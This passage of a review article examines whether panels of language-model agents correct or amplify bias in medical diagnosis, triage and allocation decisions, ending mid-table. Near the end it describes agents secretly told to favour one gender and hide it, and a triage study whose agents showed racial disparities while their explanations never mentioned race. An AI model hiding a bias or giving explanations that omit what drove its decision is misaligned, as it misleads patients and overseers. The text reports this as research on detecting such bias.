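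A more basic difficulty is that the experiment was designed to start with an error. Ke and colleagues chose cases because they had misled people, cut off the information at the point where the mistake occurred, and told the first resident to be hasty. None of the 240 first diagnoses was right, so discussion could not lower accuracy. The human doctors' leading diagnosis, by comparison, was right in about a quarter of their attempts. The experiment shows that a team can abandon a wrong diagnosis, but not how often the same team would abandon a right one, which it might do because a devil's advocate argues against both. If the first diagnosis were right in 80 cases out of 100, a panel that corrected 15 of the 20 errors but abandoned 16 of the 80 correct diagnoses would end with 79 right.

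The answers to the published cases may also have been in GPT-4 Turbo's training data, which ran to April 2023, because all 15 reports appeared between 2015 and 2023. Ke and colleagues included the unpublished case for this reason, but one case is not enough to rule out memorisation. Memorisation does not explain why the first answers were wrong, but it could explain why the right answer emerged so readily once another agent had questioned the first.

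Bousquet and Beltramin (2025) noted in a published letter about the study, *Advantages and Inconveniences of a Multi-Agent Large Language Model System*, that the doctors' low score left the panel a lot of room for improvement. They asked for a comparison with a single model and suggested "tree of thought" prompting, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning and can revise its first choice. This would separate the effect of discussion from the effect of a second attempt. They also asked how much text the discussions produce, because a doctor may ignore a long exchange of arguments, just as many doctors override useful warnings from prescribing software that issues too many.

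### Panels against a single model

Several studies include a single-model comparison. The most favourable result comes from *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models*, which introduced MAC, the panel of doctor agents that speak in turn under a supervisor. On 302 rare-disease cases, with only the information from a first consultation, the panel's leading diagnosis was right 34.1 per cent of the time, according to *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*. GPT-4 alone was right 19.7 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 16.2 per cent.

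MAC also outperformed self-consistency, a method in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is selected. This comparison is more informative because it compares specialist discussion with simple repetition. But the panel generated more text than the methods it beat, so part of its advantage may come from the additional reasoning, regardless of the roles assigned in the prompts.

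MAI-DxO has a similar problem. Nori and colleagues tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the system has to ask for each finding and pay a notional price for each test. OpenAI's o3 model alone diagnosed 78.6 per cent correctly and spent $7,850 per case on tests and visits. With the panel of five personas, it clearly used tests more efficiently, spending $2,397 per case, but its accuracy was barely higher at 79.9 per cent. A version set up for maximum accuracy reached 85.5 per cent at $7,184. The model without a panel had only a minimal prompt, and Nori and colleagues attribute the gains to a combination of the roles, the cost estimates between rounds and the pooling of several responses. The results therefore do not show how much Dr. Challenger contributed.

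Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, compared methods with closer to equal numbers of model calls, and the panel's advantage disappeared. Their panel used nine calls per question. The model chose three specialist roles, each specialist analysed the question alone, a coordinator summarised the analyses, the specialists answered again, and a last call made the decision. The other method took a vote among five separate answers from the same model. Both methods answered 1,272 questions from the US medical licensing exam.

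| Model | One answer with step-by-step reasoning | Vote over five answers | Specialist consultation, nine calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.9% | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 71.5% | 67.1% |

The panel had the larger budget but did worse than the vote with all three models, and the gap was statistically clear with two of them. It did about as well as a single answer. On 2,000 Vietnamese exam questions, the panel and the vote were within a percentage point of each other. Each step of the simplified consultation passed on at most the first 500 characters of each analysis, so a richer exchange might do better. Exam questions also supply the full case and four options, so specialists have less to discover than they would with a rare disease.

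### Predicting complications after aortic surgery

The study of patients with a torn aorta, *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications*, comes closest to clinical use. It compared a team of three specialist agents and a supervisor with a single surgeon agent. Both estimated the probability that a patient would have a stroke, a brain haemorrhage, paraplegia or a coma after the operation. The study tested each version with and without a statistical summary of 533 earlier patients, which compared those who had complications with those who didn't. The specialists discussed their estimates for up to 17 rounds, until they were within ten percentage points of one another, and the supervisor reported the average. The single surgeon had no such discussion, so here too the team used more computation.

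The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who later had a complication had received a higher risk estimate than one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Surgeon alone | Team | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **230 earlier patients** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.703 | 0.784 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 with statistics | 0.813 | 0.842 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.653 | 0.746 | 0.22 |
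| DeepSeek-V3 with statistics | 0.772 | 0.800 | 0.55 |
| **120 later patients** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.717 | 0.753 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 with statistics | 0.788 | 0.828 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.662 | 0.737 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with statistics | 0.815 | 0.801 | 0.83 |

The team scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Only about 30 of the 230 earlier patients and 19 of the 120 later ones had a complication, which is too few to detect a modest benefit. Among the earlier patients, giving GPT-5's lone surgeon the statistics raised its AUC by 0.11, more than any team added. The researchers suggest that the roles, which all ran on one model, offered different perspectives but no independent information. On the earlier patients, the best team was not significantly better than a random forest, a conventional prediction method, which scored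 0.786.

The study's Brier scores can reflect bias that the AUC misses. The AUC depends only on how the patients rank, so an agent that doubled every patient's risk would keep the same AUC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a complication and 0 for none, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave every one of the earlier patients the overall complication rate of 13 per cent would score about 0.113. DeepSeek's lone surgeon did worse, scoring 0.145 without the statistics and 0.143 with them. The team lowered these scores to 0.106 and 0.109. GPT-5's scores also improved, from 0.125 to 0.115 without the statistics and from 0.109 to 0.088 with them.

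An agent that scores worse than simply predicting the overall complication rate for everyone may be overestimating or underestimating everyone's risk. In that case, the team did remove some bias in the statistical sense. But averaging three estimates also reduces scatter, which alone would improve the score. Comparing the average estimate with the actual complication rate would distinguish the two effects.

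Neither the AUC nor a count of correct diagnoses is evidence about cognitive bias. MAC's cases contained no planted trigger, so GPT-4 may have missed a rare disease because it fixed on a common one or because it never generated the rare one as a candidate. A panel that generates more candidate diagnoses would help in either case. In *MeDxAgent*, which asks questions before it diagnoses, adding only a group of specialists to the basic system lowered accuracy. The specialists caused premature closure: they repeated one another's predictions, which raised the combined confidence, and the system stopped asking questions too soon. Accuracy improved only when the specialists were combined with other agents, some of which widened the list of candidate diagnoses.

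### A specialist's advice to a biased doctor

A direct test is to give one agent a bias and then let a specialist respond. In *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*, Hassan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with four agents running on GPT-4.1. A doctor agent questions a patient agent, gets test results from a measurement agent, and can then consult a specialist of its choice for up to five turns before giving the diagnosis. The researchers added one of 33 biases to the doctor's instructions and left the specialist's unchanged.

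Most of the 22 cognitive bias prompts concern cancer. In the supplement to *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases*, the prompt for premature closure states that the doctor has quickly decided that the patient has cancer and has "stopped considering other possibilities". The prompt for the bandwagon effect states that most physicians at the hospital diagnose these symptoms as cancer. Another 11 prompts state that the doctor is uncomfortable with the patient's race, weight, religion or another characteristic and does not trust the patient's judgement.

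| Bias in the doctor's instructions | Exam cases (MedQA) | Journal cases (NEJM) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 52% |
| Anchoring | 76% | 44% |
| Confirmation bias | 68% | 48% |
| Bandwagon effect | 68% | 24% |
| Premature closure | 48% | 44% |
| Discomfort with the patient's race | 56% | 40% |
| Discomfort with the patient's weight | 76% | 28% |

All 33 biases lowered accuracy on both sets of cases, even though a specialist was available. This is evidence against the simplest optimistic view, that one unbiased colleague is enough to correct the doctor.

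The size of the effect is much less certain. Each figure is based on 25 cases, so on the exam cases anchoring led to only one fewer correct answer, and premature closure to eight fewer. All 66 comparisons also depend on two baseline figures, and if those were too high by chance, every bias would look harmful. Two of the same researchers, working with a different group, later ran a very similar system on all 214 exam cases. Without any bias, it was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent in the earlier test.

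The experiment also does not measure how much the specialist helped, because it had no condition without one. *AgentClinic*, the simulation from which Hassan and colleagues took the prompts for the other three agents, has no specialist, so running the same biases in both simulations would provide the comparison. The specialist was also in a weak position, because it read a conversation that the biased doctor had conducted, replied in one to three sentences and had no vote. The bias stayed in the doctor's instructions to the end, so the doctor was under orders to ignore good advice, unlike a human doctor who has anchored on a diagnosis.

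Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, used a one-off suggestion instead, again with every agent on GPT-4.1. No people took part, and a "priming agent" that knew the correct diagnosis wrote the messages, such as a recommendation to consider endocrinology, and diabetes in particular. The researchers inserted these when the doctor agent's working diagnosis was changing most sharply, while the agent was either questioning the patient or consulting the specialist.

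In 25 cases, the doctor's final diagnosis was right 60 per cent of the time with no suggestion. A wrong suggestion during the conversation with the patient reduced this to 32 per cent, although the doctor could still consult a specialist afterwards. A wrong suggestion during the consultation reduced it to 40 per cent, or 48 per cent if the suggestion came with reasons. Liu and colleagues describe the consultation as the more fragile phase, but accuracy was lower when the wrong suggestion came before it, though only by two to four patients.

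The study's larger test, which covered 1,061 scenarios, does not show the same harm. The suggestion was inserted just before the consultation in every case. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent with no suggestion, 26.9 per cent with the wrong specialty and 29.7 per cent with the wrong specialty plus reasons. The right specialty with reasons gave 30.2 per cent, hardly more. Perhaps the specialists caught the errors, or perhaps any suggestion at that point makes the doctor reconsider. Baseline accuracy also ranges from 19 to 60 per cent across the study's experiments, so their results are hard to combine.

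The transcripts suggest that the plausibility of a suggested diagnosis matters. The doctor ignored three suggestions of diabetes in a patient with a rectal mass and bleeding. In a patient with fever, confusion and stiffness, it took up a wrong suggestion of viral encephalitis while consulting a neurologist. It then went back to the patient's medication and recovered the right diagnosis, a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug. In an infant with a swollen abdomen, a suggestion of a tumour led it to ask only about tumours, and it missed a bowel disorder.

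Liu and colleagues also reused nine of Hassan's cognitive biases, but put each one in a wrong suggestion from the priming agent instead of in the doctor's instructions. Across 50 cases, accuracy ranged from 44 to 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without a suggestion. Premature closure lowered accuracy by two points, compared with 32 points on the exam cases, where it was a standing instruction. Both experiments are small and they differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that much of the drop in accuracy in the earlier one came from instructing the doctor to be biased.

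The best evidence that a specialist helps comes from the runs without any suggestion, in which the doctor stated its current best diagnosis after every turn. Over all 214 cases, its accuracy rose from 43.9 per cent after the first turn to 57.9 per cent after the ninth and stayed there after the tenth. It rose to 61.2 per cent on the first turn with the specialist and 64.0 per cent on the second, then ended at 62.6 per cent. The improvement came just after accuracy had levelled off, and no new test results arrived during the consultation. The doctor might have improved as much by reviewing the case alone for another five turns, but the researchers did not test this.

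### A second model as the judge

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) ran a far larger test of a second opinion in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, using 1,273 licensing-exam cases, each run three times. A simulated patient either described the case neutrally or introduced bias by believing a wrong diagnosis and stressing whatever supported it, without leaving out the contrary facts. One of six models held the conversation and then chose among four diagnoses. Alternatively, a different model, OpenAI's o1-mini, read the finished conversation and chose the diagnosis.

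The patient's conviction pulled the models' answers toward the diagnosis the patient preferred. If the models' errors had been random, about a third would have matched that diagnosis, since each question had three wrong options. The actual share was between 47 and 81 per cent.

Zuo and colleagues report how much of the lost accuracy the second model restored, and for five of the six models the figure is about 90 per cent or more. That mixes two effects, because o1-mini was also better at neutral cases. A cleaner measure of bias is the gap between neutral and biased conversations under the same arrangement, which follows from their results:

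| Model that talks to the patient | Points lost to bias when it also decides | Points lost when o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | 5.5 |

A second judge roughly halved the effect of the bias for the four weaker models, but made little difference with Gemini 1.5 Pro and increased the effect with GPT-4o. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a second opinion can reduce a bias and not just raise accuracy. Telling the original model to look out for bias in the patient's account was less effective, changing its accuracy on the biased conversations by between −2.5 and +7.8 points.

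o1-mini decided alone, though, so the arrangement was not a consensus. It differed from the others in being a separate model built for reasoning, so its advantage did not come from a specialist role either. When o1-mini both talked to the patient and made the diagnosis, bias lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points, to 85.1 per cent. When it judged other models' conversations, its accuracy never exceeded 75.5 per cent. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the patient's bias remained in the transcript. A specialist agent that relies on a primary-care agent's account of the patient faces the same risk.

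## The case that consensus keeps or amplifies shared bias

When panel members compare answers and move towards agreement, they mostly change the answers that differ from the rest. This helps if one agent has made a mistake that the others have not. But a mistake that every agent makes does not stand out, so agreement leaves it in place, just as averaging leaves the shared lean b in the earlier formula. A vote can even make error more likely, as in Condorcet's reverse case, where each voter is usually wrong and the majority is wrong more often still. Discussion may not help either. Bai and colleagues cite an audit of medical panels in which authority or majority opinion often took the place of evidence.

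Demographic disparities are even harder to correct because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the agents all see only one version of the patient. Suppose an agent gives a Black man with a fever triage level 2, but would have given him the less urgent level 3 if the record had listed him as White. The other agents can check only whether level 2 is defensible for this fever, and it may well be. An agent that would rate the man level 3 under either label is then an outlier, and seeking agreement removes its answer along with the mistaken ones. Researchers who study hiring discrimination get around a similar problem by sending employers matched applications that differ only in details such as the applicant's name.

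A panel can enlarge a disparity as well as keep it, depending on how divided the agents are. Suppose five agents vote independently on whether a patient is urgent, and each says yes 60 per cent of the time when the patient is described as Black and 50 per cent when the same patient is described as White. The majority then says yes 68 and 50 per cent of the time, so the gap grows from 10 points to 18. If each agent says yes only 20 and 10 per cent of the time, the majority says yes about 6 and 1 per cent of the time, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. Voting therefore magnifies a disparity in borderline cases and reduces it when the agents mostly agree.

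### Emergency patients with only the race changed

*Disparity Laundering*, published in October 2026, is the most direct test of this view in medicine. Wang and colleagues took 120 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of hospital records, and wrote each as a short description. They made the counterfactual swap by inserting one word, so that "a 47-year-old male" became a Black, White, Hispanic or Asian male.

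Each panel had five copies of one model, all given the same instruction to act as an emergency physician. The models were Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma 27B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download and run. The agents independently chose a triage level and made five other decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. They then revised their answers over two rounds, and a chair acting as the attending physician wrote the final decision. In the main experiment, the agents shared their decisions with each other but not their reasons.

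The researchers varied which agents read each other's answers. In one structure, every agent read all the others. In a ring, each read its two neighbours, and in a chain, each read only the agent before it. In the fourth, a central agent read the other four, which read only the central agent. The researchers ran every combination of model and structure three times.

The table shows how many triage levels more urgent the panels rated the Black version than the White version, on average. The first number in each cell comes from the agents' independent answers and the second from the final decision.

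| Model | Everyone reads everyone | Ring | Chain | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.044 → 0.047 | 0.036 → 0.058 | 0.033 → 0.064 | 0.039 → 0.031 |
| Mistral | 0.058 → 0.069 | 0.022 → 0.019 | 0.086 → 0.053 | 0.056 → 0.025 |
| MedGemma | 0.042 → 0.053 | 0.053 → 0.058 | 0.033 → 0.039 | 0.064 → 0.039 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 → 0.025 | 0.014 → 0.025 | 0.031 → 0.039 | 0.031 → 0.042 |
| Llama | 0.061 → 0.039 | 0.053 → 0.044 | 0.050 → 0.061 | 0.047 → 0.050 |

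In all 20 combinations, the final decision gave the Black version more urgent triage on average. Of the 60 runs, 57 did the same and three showed no gap. The final decisions also favoured the Hispanic version over the White one in 19 combinations and the Asian version in 18. The other five decisions mostly followed the same pattern, with slightly more tests, scans, admissions and pain relief for Black patients.

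The evidence that discussion amplifies the gap is much weaker. Between the first answers and the final decision, the gap grew in 12 of the 20 combinations, stayed the same in one and shrank in seven. The average gap was 0.044 of a level both before and after discussion.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that every model has at least one structure in which the gap in final answers is at least as large as the gap in first answers. But agents give their first answers before reading one another's, so the structure cannot affect them, and Mistral's first-answer gap still ranges from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four structures. With that much random variation, most models would probably show a larger final gap in at least one structure even if discussion had no effect.

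The first-answer gap is also calculated from the median of the five independent answers, so it already combines the agents' views before any discussion. Comparing it with the final decision isolates the effect of the discussion and the chair, but does not show whether five agents are more or less biased than one.

In one case, a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest has had a fever since shortly after a medical procedure. All five Qwen3 agents rated the White version level 3 and kept that rating to the end. For the Black version, three agents chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After one round in which the agents read each other's answers, the two switched to level 2, and the chair confirmed that rating. The agents' first answers to the two versions differed by 0.6 of a level on average, but the final decisions differed by a whole level. A majority vote on the first answers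 would also have produced a one-level difference, whereas reporting their average would have kept the difference at 0.6.

### How large the disparity is

A gap of 0.044 of a level is small. When the agents ran on Qwen3 and all read one another's responses, the panel gave both versions of the patient the same triage level in 331 of 360 pairs. It rated the Black version as more urgent in 23 pairs and the White version in 6. Discussion barely changed the counts over all 20 combinations, about 7,200 pairs. The Black version got the more urgent rating 462 times in the first answers and 438 times in the final ones, while the White version got it 112 times at first and 121 times at the end.

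A ratio this lopsided is hard to attribute to chance, but the evidence is narrower than 7,200 pairs suggests. Every run uses the same 120 cases, all from one source, and a few borderline cases could account for many of the differences. Wang and colleagues report no significance tests and rely on the differences having a consistent direction across models.

Whether the disparity harms anyone depends partly on which version receives the right care. For 60 of the cases, the researchers compared the ratings with the triage level in the hospital record. The panels were off by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, many times the gap between the versions, and all five models underestimated urgency more often than they overestimated it. The extra urgency for Black patients therefore tended to bring their ratings slightly closer to the record. Wang and colleagues answer that care should not depend on a label,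 and that an emergency department with limited staff cannot see one patient sooner without making another wait. Average accuracy was nearly the same for both versions in every model, so a check of accuracy by race would miss the disparity.

The study's claim about sex is weaker. Using 118 cases in which sex should not matter, it found no disparity in Qwen3's independent answers or in its panels' final decisions. In the hub structure, though, the gap in scans between male and female versions shifted in ten cases after the first round of discussion, always towards more scans for men. This disparity had disappeared by the final decision. The researchers count it as bias that an audit of final decisions would miss, but it could equally be a panel correcting itself.

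### Why late corrections failed

"Disparity laundering" refers to the way each final decision looks unbiased when read alone. Wang and colleagues first tried to remove the disparity at the last step. In one version, they instructed the chair to base every decision on the clinical presentation and ignore race. In another, they gave the chair the case without any mention of race. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level in any combination, sometimes widening it and sometimes narrowing it.

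Masking race from the chair fails because the chair also reads the five agents' final ratings, which the label has already affected. If all five have rated the Black version level 2 and the White version level 3, the chair can't infer race from the ratings, but it will still tend to confirm level 2 for the Black version and level 3 for the White version.

Reading the agents' explanations would not have exposed the disparity. In a further experiment, Qwen3 and Mistral agents explained each decision, and the final triage levels differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs. None of their 1,983 explanations mentioned race. The disparity was about as large as before, which suggests that it does not depend on the agents exchanging only numbers.

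When the researchers asked the agents to correct themselves, the gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations, and Phi-4's average gap rose from 0.033 to 0.078. Every prompt began with a warning that language models can rely on stereotypes and an instruction to make the same decision they would make for an identical patient of another group.

Wang and colleagues explain this by arguing that the disparity comes from how the team combines its answers, so no single agent can correct it. But their first-answer figures are evidence against that explanation, because the gap existed before the agents had read one another's answers. The warning may have drawn attention to race and led agents that expected bias against Black patients to compensate by rating them as more urgent. An agent that sees only one version of the case cannot check whether it has overcorrected.

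### Showing the panel several versions of the patient

The remedy in *Disparity Laundering*, which Wang and colleagues call a Diverse-Perspective Ensemble, follows from the argument about what agents can see. Each of the five agents receives a different version of the case. Four versions give the race as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the fifth leaves it out. The agents discuss the case as before, and the chair reads their ratings along with the text that has no race label.

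To test this, they compared two agents at the end of the discussion, one that had read the Black version and one that had read the White version. When every agent read all the others, the gap between these two was 67 to 94 per cent smaller than the ordinary panel's final gap. In the chain, where no agent read all the others, the gap stayed large for two models and grew for three others. With Mistral it reached 0.138 of a level, compared with 0.053 for the ordinary chain.

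These percentages measure disagreement inside the panel and don't directly measure how it treats patients. The panel receives all five versions whatever the patient's actual race, so its decision cannot vary with the label in any of the four structures, including the chain. The gap is smaller when everyone reads everyone mostly because agents that started with different ratings ended with the same one. In one published example, they began with levels 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4 and all finished on 3, the level that the agents with the Black and Asian versions had chosen at the start. The team's decision is the same whatever the patient's race, but that doesn't show that the level is correct.

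A simpler remedy, removing race from the text given to every agent, worked as well. It made the gap zero by construction, and accuracy differed from the ordinary panel's by no more than 0.04 of a level. Running the whole panel once for each version and averaging the decisions also made the gap zero, but took several times as much computation.

The more elaborate design would be useful if details such as a name, language or neighbourhood still revealed race after the explicit label was deleted. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping the design, but their cases contained only the explicit label, so they did not test it. Deleting a label also works only for information that doctors do not need, and they often need to know the patient's sex.

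None of these panels had specialist roles, and all the models were small compared with the leading ones of 2026. A panel of cardiologist and radiologist agents might behave differently. One panel did include an agent from each of the five models, with Qwen3 as chair and each agent reading all the others' answers. The panel's gap fell from 0.044 in the first answers to 0.017 in the final decision, but all three runs still favoured the Black version, as did every member at the end of the discussion.

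### Chains of agents that choose between people

An experiment outside medicine did use specialist roles, and the agents' preferences grew stronger as they passed their reasons along. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, adapted 70 scenarios from Discrim-Eval, Anthropic's test of discrimination in AI models. In the original test, a model decides whether to approve one person for, say, a visa, a loan or a transplant, and models tend to approve almost everyone. In the new version, an agent compares three people of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds in nearly the same situation. It must divide a probability of 1 between them according to who should have priority, and give a reason.

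In the basic set-up, four copies of one model answered in turn, each after reading the scenario and the reasoning of all the agents before it. Li and colleagues then replaced the identical agents with doctor, engineer, lawyer and merchant agents. Other chains used functions such as judge, analyst, reflector and summariser, or mixed functions with professions.

They measured bias with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is zero if all three people get a probability of one third, and it rises as the agent concentrates its probability on one of them. With the probabilities sorted from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₖ₎, the published formula is

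**G = Σₗ (2l − k − 1) p₍ₗ₎ / (k − 1)**

where k is the number of options. For the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 this gives 0.4, but the paper's worked example gives 0.267, because it divides by k instead of k − 1. The choice does not affect any comparison between agents, since it multiplies every value by the same factor. With three options and division by k, G is simply two-thirds of the difference between the highest and lowest probability.

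| Model | Identical agents, first → fourth | Four professions, first → fourth |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 → 0.186 | 0.137 → 0.170 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 → 0.384 | 0.245 → 0.347 |
| Step-1-flash | 0.070 → 0.085 | 0.075 → 0.090 |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 → 0.109 | 0.072 → 0.099 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 → 0.163 | 0.087 → 0.151 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 → 0.194 | 0.206 → 0.225 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 → 0.212 | 0.153 → 0.202 |
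| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.149 → 0.119 | 0.154 → 0.136 |

Seven of the eight models became more decisive along both kinds of chain, while Gemini-1.5-pro became less decisive. If the tables follow the worked example, the gap between the people GPT-4o favoured most and least grew from about 12 to 16 percentage points with identical agents. Giving the agents professions made little difference. Compared with identical agents, the proportional increase was smaller in five of the seven models that became more decisive, about the same in DeepSeek-R1 and larger in GPT-4o-mini.

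The coefficient rose from the first agent to the last in all eight models, both with functions and with the mixture. The reflector, whose task was to evaluate the earlier analyses, lowered it from the previous agent's level in six models, but the summariser that followed raised it in all eight.

More communication generally led to more concentration. Agents that read all the earlier reasoning became more decisive than agents that read only the previous agent's. When Li and colleagues joined four groups of fully connected agents end to end, GPT-4o's coefficient rose from 0.067 to 0.133 after the first group, but only to 0.160 after the fourth. A panel that mixed DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o-mini ended at 1.44 times its starting coefficient, compared with 1.20 times for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 2.04 times for GPT-4o-mini alone.

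### Whether growing confidence is prejudice

The Gini coefficient measures how strongly an agent prefers one person over the others, but not whom it prefers or why. In one published example, three people aged 50, 80 and 90 need a kidney transplant. The first agent gives the 50-year-old a probability of 0.8 because a younger patient will probably benefit for longer, and the last agent gives 0.9. Some people would call this preference age discrimination, and others would call it a legitimate medical consideration. The coefficient rises in either case, as it would if a panel of cardiologists became surer of a correct diagnosis.

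The prompts also make the results hard to interpret. The agents are told to take age, race and gender into account and are then required to say who should have priority, so an agent that prefers one person on these grounds is following its instructions. The three people are also not always equal in other respects. In a published hiring example, only one candidate has launched a diversity programme, and the agents cite this as a reason for choosing that candidate.

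Li and colleagues found that the last agent in a DeepSeek-V3 chain tended to choose younger people, women and Black people across the 70 scenarios, which suggests that the preferences are not random. To show that the chain amplified a prejudice, one would also want the first agent's choices, to see whether later agents chose different people or only became more confident in the same choices. Scenarios in which the people differed only in something trivial, such as a case number, would show how much confidence grows without any demographic information.

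Another example separates the bias caused by an initial remark from the bias the chain adds. A Gemini model assessing three work visa applicants gave the 40-year-old a probability of 0.4 and the 60- and 90-year-olds 0.3 each. The researchers then added a sentence stating that young people are often responsible for innovative achievements. The first agent now gave the youngest applicant 0.6, and the other three agents gave 0.7. Two-thirds of the shift therefore happened before any agent had read another's answer. Developers expect this design to catch anchoring, but the later agents added to the effect of an irrelevant remark instead of correcting it.

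### Stereotypes that spread between agents

The experiment in *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty with the Gini coefficient because its questions have a definite right answer. The questions come from three established tests of stereotyping. One asks which of two colleagues got drunk at an office party, when the text mentions only their nationalities. The text gives too little information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown", and the other two options are stereotypes. Four agents discussed each question for up to four rounds.

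The researchers had some agents represent the two social groups in the question, some represent unrelated groups, and some represent no group. They prompted the agents to cooperate, debate critically or compete on behalf of their group. The table gives the share of conversations on BBQ, one of the three tests, that ended without a stereotyped answer.

| | GPT-4.1-mini, rival groups | GPT-4.1-mini, no group | Llama-3.1-8B, rival groups | Llama-3.1-8B, no group |
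|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 86.4% | 93.1% | 49.9% | 66.0% |
| Four agents, cooperating | 84.3% | 93.1% | 40.6% | 59.6% |
| Four agents, debating | 77.6% | 92.8% | 43.8% | 64.1% |
| Four agents, competing | 26.7% | 86.5% | 17.7% | 53.2% |

The largest losses came when agents represented rival groups and were told to advocate for them. Few medical panels work like that. The closest equivalent to a medical panel is a set of cooperating agents with no assigned group. With GPT-4.1-mini, these agents did as well as a single agent on BBQ and were within 1.5 points of it on the other two tests. Under the same conditions, Llama-3.1-8B lost 6 points on BBQ and 10 to 12 on the others, so a weaker model can do worse on a panel than alone, even without instructions to compete.

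The measure is also stricter for panels than for single agents. In the paper, a conversation counts as free of stereotypes only if all four agents end with "unknown". If four agents were each right 93.1 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right in only 75 per cent of conversations. The cooperating GPT-4.1-mini agents therefore matched the single agent on a harder test. A majority vote among them might have done better than one agent, but the study does not report that comparison.

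Stereotyped answers spread mainly in the first round of discussion, and new ones rarely appeared after that. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes the agents already share, which let them agree at once. Panels also did better when each agent could read fewer of the others. With five cooperating Llama-3.1-70B agents from rival groups, 83.9 per cent of conversations ended without a stereotype when the agents were arranged in a chain, compared with 70.7 per cent when every agent read all the others. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding about how much history agents read. In the triage study, by contrast, no structure was consistently better or worse.

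### When a small lean becomes a consensus

These results conflict less than they seem to if amplification depends on how readily agents follow one another. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models this with an equation that physicists developed for magnets, in which many small particles tend to align with their neighbours. For a choice between two options, let m be the panel's average position, from −1 if every agent chooses the first option to +1 if every agent chooses the second. The position in the next round is

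**m(t + 1) = tanh[β(J·m(t) + h)]**

Here h is each agent's initial bias, J is how strongly it tends to conform, and β is high when its answers have little randomness. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1.

Suppose the agents start evenly divided, have a slight lean towards the second option (h = 0.05) and conform with a strength of J = 1. If their answers are quite random (β = 0.5), the panel settles at m = 0.05, so about 52 or 53 per cent of agents choose the favoured option. If their answers are less random (β = 2), the same lean brings the panel to about m = 0.97, and 98 per cent choose it. The change comes when β times J passes 1, because each round of conformity then adds more agreement than randomness takes away.

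That sharp threshold applies to very large groups, and in panels of three to ten agents the change is more gradual. Okawa looked for this gradual change by varying the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. In one task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios, and bias was measured as the proportion of American companies. In another, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better, and bias meant preferring answers from their own model. At a temperature of 0.1, a modest initial lean became a biased consensus within one or two rounds, and the quality of the decisions fell. Panels at 0.8 and above resisted the bias better. The effect was also weaker in panels of differing agents.

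Developers can easily make a panel's answers more repeatable by lowering the temperature, but in these experiments that also made shared bias more likely to take over. Wang and colleagues used only one temperature, 0.7, so their study does not show whether the triage gap would grow at lower settings.

### A hidden instruction and an outside predictor

Another kind of experiment controls how many agents share a bias. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (May 2026) had agents predict which Portuguese secondary-school students would fail a course. The researchers secretly told some agents to favour female students (or, in other runs, male students) in borderline cases and not to mention this in their answers. The bias was planted, but the researchers knew exactly which agents had it.

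The simplest system had one prediction agent. A second added an explanation agent, which summarised patterns in the data for the prediction agent to read. The third also included a judge agent and a conventional statistical model trained on data from earlier students. If the prediction agent and the statistical model agreed on whether a student would fail, the system used the statistical model's probability. If they disagreed, the judge decided.

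The measure adds the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's, both compared with a run without the hidden instruction. A value of 0.20 means a combined shift of 20 percentage points. The figures below are averages over five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus) for mathematics students, with the hidden instruction to favour girls.

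| Agents with the hidden instruction | Without statistical model and judge | With statistical model and judge | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
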